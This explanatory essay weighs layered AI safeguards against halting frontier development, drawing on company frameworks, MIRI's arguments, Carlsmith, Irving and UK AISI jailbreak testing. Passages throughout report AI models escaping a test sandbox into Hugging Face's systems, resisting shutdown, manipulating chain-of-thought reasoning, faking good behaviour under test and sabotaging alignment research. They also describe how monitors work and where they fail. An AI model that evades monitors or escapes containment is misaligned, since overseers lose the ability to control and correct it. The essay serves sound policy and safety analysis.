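# Can AI Risk Be Managed with Guardrails, or Must Frontier Development Be Halted?

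## What guardrails and a halt on development mean

Guardrails, or safeguards, are measures to keep an AI system from causing harm, whether developers build them into the model or put them around it. A halt means no longer training systems more capable than those that already exist. People disagree about which can manage the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some expect several imperfect safeguards together to keep the risks acceptable. Others expect a capable enough system to get past any combination of safeguards, and conclude that nobody should build one. A third group would continue development only as fast as evidence of safety allows.

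By late 2026, the argument had spread to employees of the companies building frontier models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November 24 Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described debates around these two leading American developers. According to the report, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release those models safely, and the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

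The mildest course under discussion was restricted release, in which a company offers outsiders only part of what its model can do. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. In September it planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A stricter course was to keep a model for internal use only. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. The company had no plans to release it, but told Axios that this was ordinary practice for exploratory models (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The last course was to stop training stronger models altogether, which some insiders favored because they doubted that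 a technical fix exists.

OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal model still runs on real computers and does real work. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Mills's two dozen sources are anonymous and too few to show how common their view is among thousands of employees, but the companies at least acknowledge on the record that the problem is real.

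### The kinds of guardrail

Developers rarely rely on one guardrail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes their strategy as defense in depth, which means combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the report compares these safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which work as long as their holes don't line up.

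Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a model that can run code and operate other software, to break into a hospital's network. The request, and whatever the agent does about it, would meet the guardrails in roughly this order:

1. Training. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests and for behaving well unprompted. The aim is to stop the agent from attempting the break-in at all.
2. Input and output filters. Separate programs screen what the user types and what the model produces, to catch a dangerous request that the model would have gone along with.
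3. Monitoring. Automated detectors, with people behind them, follow the agent's actions over time, to catch an attack that looks harmless one step at a time.
4. Sandboxes and access limits. The agent runs in an isolated computing environment with few permissions, so that an attack nobody noticed still cannot reach the hospital.
5. Protection of model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Encryption and rules that require several people to approve access aim to stop a thief, or the model itself, from running a copy elsewhere without the other guardrails.
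6. Incident response. Staff investigate, cut off access, repair the fault and report it, to limit the damage from an attack that got through and to prevent the next one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets the order of guardrails by the stage a model has reached. The sandbox comes first, because a model still in research has no outside users whose requests need filtering. Alignment tests and close monitoring follow once staff begin to use the model, and protections against misuse at scale come with public release.

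Monitoring is the layer OpenAI has described most concretely, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions and any written reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

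Software can do a lot in half an hour, so a monitor on that schedule can cut an attack short but cannot guarantee preventing one. Prevention therefore depends heavily on limits on access. OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that a single compromised component does not by itself open a path to the internet. Limits on access also need monitoring to back them up. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the Hugging Face intrusion showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

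### Misuse and loss of control

The hospital attack began with a person. Take the person away, and the same guardrails face a different job.

Misuse is people using a model to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. One likely cause of loss of control is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

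OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 rulebook for severe risks, lists separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitors catch abusers before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, the company might argue that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions would prevent harm, that oversight would detect an attempt to cause harm, or that the system's design leaves the model no way to act.

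Several layers of guardrails work less well when the model itself is misaligned. Filters look for dangerous requests, but a misaligned agent could do damage while carrying out an innocent one. Vetting users does little, because the threat comes from the model, whoever the user is. A company monitoring for malicious users can tolerate missing some for a while, because early, small cases teach its staff what to look for, and they can close the accounts. But a model able to recognize a monitor might behave well until the stakes were high, and closing an account would not help much if every copy of the model had the same flaw.

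Monitors also depend heavily on the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on this text is "progressively diminishing". Models have become smarter even without written reasoning, and better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. In OpenAI's governance framework, the highest of three tiers for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring it and its chain of thought cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, but such monitoring cannot be what makes a top-tier model safe, because the tier is defined by its failure.

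Misuse and loss of control also require protections at different times. Outside users can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so a company can put many of its protections in place at release. Loss of control can begin earlier, during training or internal testing. The *Preparedness Framework* reflects this difference in its two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level, which makes existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level, which could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

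Containment, which limits what a system can reach and affect, carries over best from misuse to loss of control because it does not depend on who is behind an action. Protections that depend on a model's good character are harder to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 rulebook, called the directions for misuse safeguards fine but some of those for misalignment "quite worrying". It found it unclear in both cases how much assurance would be enough. Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and loss of control to blur in real incidents, since an agent that someone trains for attacks may go well beyond what its operator wanted.

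### From prohibition to pacing

Proposals for restraint differ on which systems they cover and on what would let work resume.

A permanent prohibition would rule out superintelligence, AI substantially more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whatever researchers later learned about safety. Some signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, come close to arguing for one. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary", which is a reason never to build it.

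The text they signed is milder. It calls for a conditional halt, which would lift once there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) presented it as a ban, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Who is right depends on whether the conditions can be met. If no research could produce a consensus about a system that nobody has built, the halt would never end.

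A conditional pause instead lets developers keep training by default until tests find a dangerous capability, then requires them to stop until they have safeguards for it. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes such a scheme, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This agreement is weaker than it looks, because most of the dispute is about which capabilities count as sufficiently dangerous.

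OpenAI made such a pause in August 2026. After the Hugging Face intrusion, and with early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI itself chose the trigger and decided when the work could restart.

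Pacing means continuing development at a rate limited by evidence that safeguards are keeping up. It differs from a conditional pause mainly in the burden of proof. Work continues under a conditional pause unless a test finds danger, whereas strict pacing makes it wait for evidence of safety. If that evidence never arrives, strict pacing results in a halt. OpenAI moved toward the stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), where it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

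### Why some call the choice all-or-nothing

Some people see only two options, despite the many intermediate positions, because they are considering a model smarter than its overseers. Such models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", one researcher told Mills, and many of the schemes that have worked so far would then "go out the window". Success with weaker models would therefore be poor evidence about the stronger one. If the first serious failure were irreversible, developers could not repair the stack afterwards, as engineers do after an accident. And if the risk begins in training, as Anthropic's reply implies, a narrower release comes too late, and the only decision left is whether to train the model.

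Competition provides another argument for the same view. The experts Nolan consulted warned that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. The most dangerous model in the world might then come from one of those rivals and be no safer. On this account, restraint achieves little unless it binds every developer.

The first argument is much stronger for superintelligence than for the models of 2026, which by Mills's account had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. The two positions also overlap. A halt would leave today's models in use, and they would still need guardrails. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the Critical level until it could build better controls. Pachocki wants stronger alignment and monitoring, as well as coordinated slowdowns where confidence in those safeguards falls short.

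### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and other AI work could continue. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but the leading labs did not pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* noted that the superintelligence statement of 2025 built on earlier letters, such as the center's own 2023 warning about extinction. The statement eventually gathered more than 130,000 signatures. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the tools to slow down if that became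 necessary. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, while Anthropic maintained that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, also urged countries that month to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week, "We can't pause," because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

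## The case for halting: capable systems will find a way through any safeguard

The best-known argument that a capable enough AI system will get past any safeguard is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares were not worried about any system that existed when they wrote it.

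The argument against relying on guardrails has five premises:

1. A capable system searches for routes to its aims, including routes its developers did not foresee.
2. The developers must close every harmful route, even those nobody has imagined, while the system needs only one.
3. Developers can test safeguards only on systems weaker than the ones those safeguards must finally hold.
4. The first serious failure may be irreversible.
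5. Training cannot yet ensure that the system does not want a way through.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe how a system behaves, without implying that it has feelings. In the same sense, people say that a chess program wants to win when it defends its pieces and exploits its opponent's mistakes.

Suppose a company trains a superintelligence. Its developers can't be sure that its aims are harmless (5). If its aims are harmful, it will look for a way around the guardrails (1), and there probably is one, because the developers would have had to think of every possible way to block them all (2). Tests on weaker systems won't reliably reveal the gap (3). If the first serious failure puts the system beyond anyone's control, the developers can't close the gap afterwards either (4). The conclusion is that nobody should train such a system until at least one of these conditions changes.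 This conclusion also depends on a halt being possible and less dangerous than continuing.

The argument would fail without some of these premises. If training reliably produced harmless aims, an open route would matter much less, although people could still misuse the system. If developers could close every route, the system's aims would hardly matter. And if people could always recover from failures, safety could improve as it has in aviation, through accidents and repairs. The premise about testing mostly follows from irreversibility. Developers can't safely try their guardrails on a system able to overpower everyone, because people might not recover from a failed trial.

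Someone can be much less confident than the book and still want a halt, because none of the premises has to be certain. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that the system has harmful aims, times the chance that it then gets through the safeguards, times the chance that nobody can recover. With chances of 20%, 50% and 50%, chosen only for illustration, the result is 5%. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, which requires all three to be close to certain. Kraus finds such confidence premature but adds that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

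### Space probes, reactors and computer security

In a chapter called "A Cursed Problem", Yudkowsky and Soares compare making a superintelligence safe with three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond. Computer defenses have to withstand the most unusual case an intelligent attacker can find, and with a superintelligence the attacker might be the system they are meant to contain.

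Yudkowsky develops the comparison with probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). NASA's engineers could not visit the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact, so they could not send a fix. Guardrails that depend on staff being able to retrain a system or shut it down have the same weakness, because a failure could disable those abilities.

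Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, as an example of the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no chamber on Earth reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are much worse off, because they understand the inner workings of their models far less well than NASA understood space.

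Unlike a probe, an AI may be able to tell when it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares this problem to deciding whether to trust someone with money. Lending them ten dollars won't tell you whether to trust them with a billion, since a thief can work out which sum is worth stealing. A misaligned AI could likewise behave well while it is too weak to win.

Kraus objects that analogies can mislead, especially about a technology without a clear precedent. When a comparison makes the problem look easier, Yudkowsky and Soares respond by listing ways superintelligence would be worse than nuclear weapons, such as its ability to improve and copy itself. But that is another analogy, and Kraus counters that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far been mostly harmless chatbots. The failed probes show that competent people can fail at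 things they understand well when they get no second attempt. They can't show how often that would happen with AI, and many other probes have worked.

### Why training may not settle what a system wants

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Their main analogy is evolution, which favored humans who survived and reproduced but left them with a taste for ice cream. A model rewarded for helpfulness and honesty might similarly end up with aims that fit its training but lead to strange behavior outside it.

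The analogy to evolution is weaker than it looks. As Kraus points out, AI developers can stop partway through, check the results and add better test cases, which no engineer could do with evolution. Developers also have to build products that customers want and regulators permit. But these checks only correct faults that someone notices. A system that behaved well whenever it recognized a test would pass, so the checks work best against unwanted aims that show in its behavior before it becomes dangerous.

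### Keeping the system in a box

An old proposal was to keep an advanced AI in a physical and digital "box", where it could affect the world only by talking to a few wary gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the book's online supplement. They agree that a box could be safe if developers sealed the computers inside thick concrete and kept everybody away. But then the AI couldn't cure cancer or invent anything, and developers build AI because they want it to change the world.

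Suppose instead that the AI may speak to one person, Alice, who builds the technology it designs. She needs a superintelligence because she can't work everything out herself, so she will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. In effect, the AI can act in the world through her without manipulating her, though the authors think it probably could manipulate her too. Yudkowsky once played a boxed AI in a private chat and persuaded the other player to let him out, even though that player had staked $20 on keeping him in and Yudkowsky had staked nothing. The authors' broader point is that the channel that makes the system useful is also a channel for harm.

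The argument that capable systems will get through any safeguard is strongest for inventions that nobody can check. A mathematical proof is useful even if nobody trusts its author, as long as a simple program can verify each step. Developers could in principle confine an AI system to such work, but they would give up most of what they hope to gain from the system.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that developers won't try to confine their models. Companies connect them to the internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email, because such models make more money. On this view, a company that kept its AI tightly confined would lose out to a more reckless competitor. Companies do confine some models some of the time, with sandboxes and network controls. But those models still have to do real work, and companies loosen the limits as the work expands.

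Turning the system off may not work as a last resort. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can shut down individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines, so "There's no single plug to pull." Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. MIRI goes further and predicts that AI agents will soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. If MIRI is right, people would have to shut such agents down before they escaped.

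### Controlling wants and controlling options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. In his *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best option for going rogue to its best option for cooperating. Training is mainly a form of motivation control. Option control includes sandboxes, access limits and monitors, as well as rewards that make cooperation more attractive.

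The argument for a halt needs premises about both option control and motivation control, because either one, if perfect, would be enough on its own to make a system safe.

Carlsmith thinks the core difficulty for option control is that an advanced AI might use strategies that people could not have thought of beforehand, or could not recognize as harmful while they were under way. Even an adversary of equal ability can be hard to stop. For example, if a robber is trying to steal a painting from a museum and an equally skilled robber is hired to guard it, the guard may see countless ways to take it, most of them innocent-looking until too late, and be unable to block them all. A superintelligence would also have ways that the guard had never imagined.

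This leads to the more troubling hypothesis that only another superintelligence could stop one. If so, developers would need superintelligent guards, which could cooperate with the system they guarded to take over. Kraus is more hopeful because, by the time a superintelligence appears, billions of people and perhaps billions of capable AI agents might resist any single system that tried to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. Kraus thinks the agents' alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

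Carlsmith expects that blocking superhuman strategies will require superhuman help, but this help might come from weaker or more specialized systems working with people, rather than from another superintelligent agent. Partial success also helps, since an AI may decide against going rogue if its chances are poor enough. Carlsmith is still skeptical of any plan that depends on option control to contain a full superintelligence, and thinks developers will probably need a mature science of motivation control by then. He finds option control most promising for earlier, weaker systems, whose work could help build that science.

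### The case from outside MIRI

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international ban. Miotti writes that existing weapons are tools that people direct, while a superintelligence would pursue objectives of its own. Pre-release tests and export controls might deal with a dangerous tool, but they don't give anyone control of a superintelligence. Miotti sees "no technical solution in sight" and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Even if a scientist found a solution, nothing would stop a company or country from going ahead without it.

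Miotti also doubts that the companies will keep their own safeguards. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, point to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. The report came shortly after OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. If the report was accurate, a company can remove a safeguard by reorganizing, without any AI attacking it. That is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but it has less bearing on whether well-run layers of safeguards could withstand a capable system.

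In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, former British defence secretary Des Browne contrasts AI development with the first nuclear test in 1945. Before the test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne writes that leading AI scientists have no such calculation, and that many of them warn of extinction. The contrast is fair, although a missing proof of safety is not itself evidence that disaster is likely.

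Geoffrey Irving takes a more moderate position. He worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and in 2026 co-founded a research nonprofit called Resolution. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said the leading companies broadly share a plan to train models to have good character, use models to help supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behavior. "I think that could work," Irving said, but he knew of no strong argument that it would. He expects a "phase shift" as systems pass human level, and none of the companies' evidence comes from systems that have gone through it.

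Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind model of about 2022. Training made it fairly good at avoiding racist statements, mostly while answering factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racist statements on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. One early model is weak evidence about later ones, and Irving acknowledges that generalization may improve as models do. Still, the change from questions to poems was tiny compared with a change from subhuman to superhuman abilities.

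Irving and Amodei had already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected good behavior in training to carry over as models grew. Irving is less confident that it will, partly because an experiment that produces a weak model can be repeated, while a serious alignment failure may leave nobody able to try again. He thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20. He wants governments to slow development now.

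### How capable is capable enough?

Present systems already meet the first premise in part. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which AI systems schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown. The two OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 found a route their developers had not meant to leave open. These cases show that models can search for ways around an obstacle, but not that they have a lasting wish to escape human control or could survive a determined effort to stop them.

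Supporters of a halt can't say at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky conceded in TIME in 2023 that key thresholds "may not be obvious" and that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen when, which he considers a reason to stop early. *The Problem*, MIRI's short statement of its case, adds that AI is unlikely to stay at human level for long. In board games and protein structure prediction, AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them.

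Power over the world may not follow so quickly. Kraus accepts that a superintelligence could speed up science a great deal, but doubts that an only moderately superhuman one could easily invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories. In the book's takeover story, an AI called Sable starts out able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and ends up spreading across space. But an AI that is good at mathematics isn't necessarily good at sabotage, so one dramatic ability is a poor sign that an AI has become dangerous.

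The line also depends on the defenders. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of its cyberattacks or of the plague it releases, which Kraus finds implausible. With tighter security at AI companies and biology labs, a system would have to be more capable to succeed. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems cannot overcome the countermeasures against them but can still greatly improve humanity's defenses. A halt imposed too early would forgo that help. But a developer might not know its systems had left the sweet spot until a guardrail failed.

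### Must every failure be final?

Gruetzemacher sorts losses of control into three classes by severity and treats some as manageable. An accidental loss of control calls for automatic circuit breakers, while an adversarial one, in which the system resists, calls for measures that escalate in stages.

Yudkowsky accepts that some failures will be survivable but argues that this doesn't help much, because a project can include many recoverable mistakes and still allow only one attempt overall. *Irretrievability* compares AI safety with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. French soldiers could lose many small fights without losing the country, and the German invasion of 1940 took time, but not enough for France to learn where its defenses were wrong and rebuild them.

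That reply doesn't settle how much developers would learn from the recoverable mistakes. Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could kill everyone. If abilities grew smoothly, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky answers that the step to lethal systems is large however fast abilities grow, because a system that could win against humanity faces different choices from one that couldn't. One commenter on his essay replied that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to some degree, and that the essay doesn't establish how far. This seems right, and nobody has measured how much carries over.

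Early failed takeover attempts might at least alert people. In a discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant conceded that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expected stronger rivals later. The participant still thought a system with a 95% chance would be in a significantly different situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warnings will be clear enough. In *Will there be warning shots?* they suggest that AI systems may never do anything clearly alarming while they are too weak to be dangerous. Each escape attempt would be slightly more competent than the last, and people would get used to them. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* adds that a warning is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to fix the fault. Kraus thinks they underrate how far public alarm could change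 policy. In a September 2026 article for TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", implying that there had already been some.

### Could AI solve the problem first?

Kraus thinks perhaps the most important reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Near-future systems might be clever enough to have useful ideas and well-behaved enough to share them honestly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. But people have found faults in proposed safeguards, so they can reject some bad solutions, even if they can't yet certify a good one.

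Researchers at Anthropic say that if the models that take over alignment research are themselves misaligned, developers will at best lose an enormous amount of useful work because they can't trust their best tools. At worst, developers will trust the models, and the models will sabotage the research without anyone noticing.

Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, that he was not claiming alignment was beyond human science, given a century and unlimited retries. A halt would provide some of that time but no retries with fully capable systems, so researchers would need to learn much more than they do today from theory or from experiments on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more modest request for people who remain unsure of the argument. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of their book against a critical review, they ask that governments at least build the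 ability to pause AI development later, in case stronger evidence of the danger arrives.

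## The case for layered safeguards

People who would keep building frontier models under guardrails mostly accept that every guardrail has holes, but unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they don't conclude that development must stop. No industry that handles dangerous technology relies on a perfect barrier, and some have become very safe anyway. Safeguards improve when people attack and repair them on real systems, so somebody has to build those systems. With enough layers, someone should be able to catch and correct a failure before it becomes a catastrophe.

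On this view, developers can manage the risk without closing every route to harm, as long as they stop most attempts early and leave themselves time to deal with the rest.

### Swiss cheese and nuclear reactors

The comparison of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese comes from the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, so even a slice with many holes can be worth adding if it is solid where the others have holes.

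Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast layered safeguards with the search for a single, extremely dependable safety technique. They doubt that any one technique could be dependable enough, partly because hardware breaks and people make mistakes when they write safety code. If safety rests on one technique with a 1% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 1%. With ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent.

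If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, which is worse than with a single good technique. Nobody has shown that AI safeguards fail independently, so one in ten billion is not an estimate of the real risk. The calculation only explains why an engineer might prefer several mediocre protections to one good one.

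Nuclear safety combines protections that act at different times. Engineers design a plant to run reliably, surveillance detects faults that occur anyway, and emergency response limits the harm if both fail. An AI company can combine safeguards in the same way, using training to prevent harmful model behavior, monitoring to detect it, and incident response to limit the damage.

Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear reactors as an example of engineering in which mistakes have severe consequences. Supporters of layered safeguards can cite the same example, since people have run hundreds of reactors for decades. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima did great damage, but engineers elsewhere could learn from them. A superintelligence, unlike a reactor, could search for weaknesses in its own containment, and if it escaped, people might not be able to learn from the failure.

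Aviation uses layers too. An article in Lawfare describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies, while other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it can land. Computer security is a closer comparison because the danger comes from an intelligent opponent. The security engineer Marius Horatau writes in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break out, so they add further defenses and monitoring to limit the damage.

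### How developers and official reviewers describe the approach

The leading developers also appeal to defense in depth. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists it as a core principle in its published account of how it thinks about safety and alignment. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety proposes a range of techniques and explicitly appeals to defense in depth against misuse. Dung and Mai also cite the researcher Neel Nanda, who thinks of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one layer among several.

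The most authoritative official account is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February. They treat defense in depth as a core principle of risk management and report progress in building systems with several effective layers of safeguards. But they also found that attackers "still succeed at a high rate" and that models' worst-case robustness has improved slowly. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are especially hard to safeguard because a developer cannot monitor a copy running on a stranger's computer, and the stranger can remove its protections.

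The experts therefore also look for protection beyond the companies. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, they give societal resilience a critical role, including stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. Supporting these safeguards does not mean endorsing continued development. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out. A government could, without contradiction, want layered safeguards for today's models and a halt to the development of stronger ones.

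### The record against misuse

The best public evidence that safeguards are improving comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose experts look for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the better-protected model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time needed to find a "universal" jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

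A more recent figure is similar. In May 2026, the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The protection is very uneven, though. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the red team described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributed improvements in protection to the companies' effort and investment, not to the models becoming more capable. This is partly encouraging, because companies can improve protection by investing in it. But it also means that protection won't automatically keep up as models advance, and that a company can neglect whole categories of harm.

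Six hours is less than a working day for an expert, and the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But most people who want to misuse a model aren't experts, and hours of suspicious requests would give a company's monitors a chance to notice and close the account. A safeguard that only delays an attacker can be valuable if another layer makes use of the delay. The published hours don't show how often monitors catch attackers in time.

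The testing also supports the claim that safeguards improve when they are tested on real systems. The AI Security Institute reports that joint exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Another exercise, with the security company Grey Swan, identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Developers can try to fix weaknesses once they know about them, and they could hardly have found so many without real systems to test.

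### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much of the protection outside AI systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a transformative technology that people can keep under control, much as they have other technologies. They distinguish two ways of dealing with its dangers. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licenses or bans on open-weight models. Resilience means acting in advance to reduce the damage when harm occurs.

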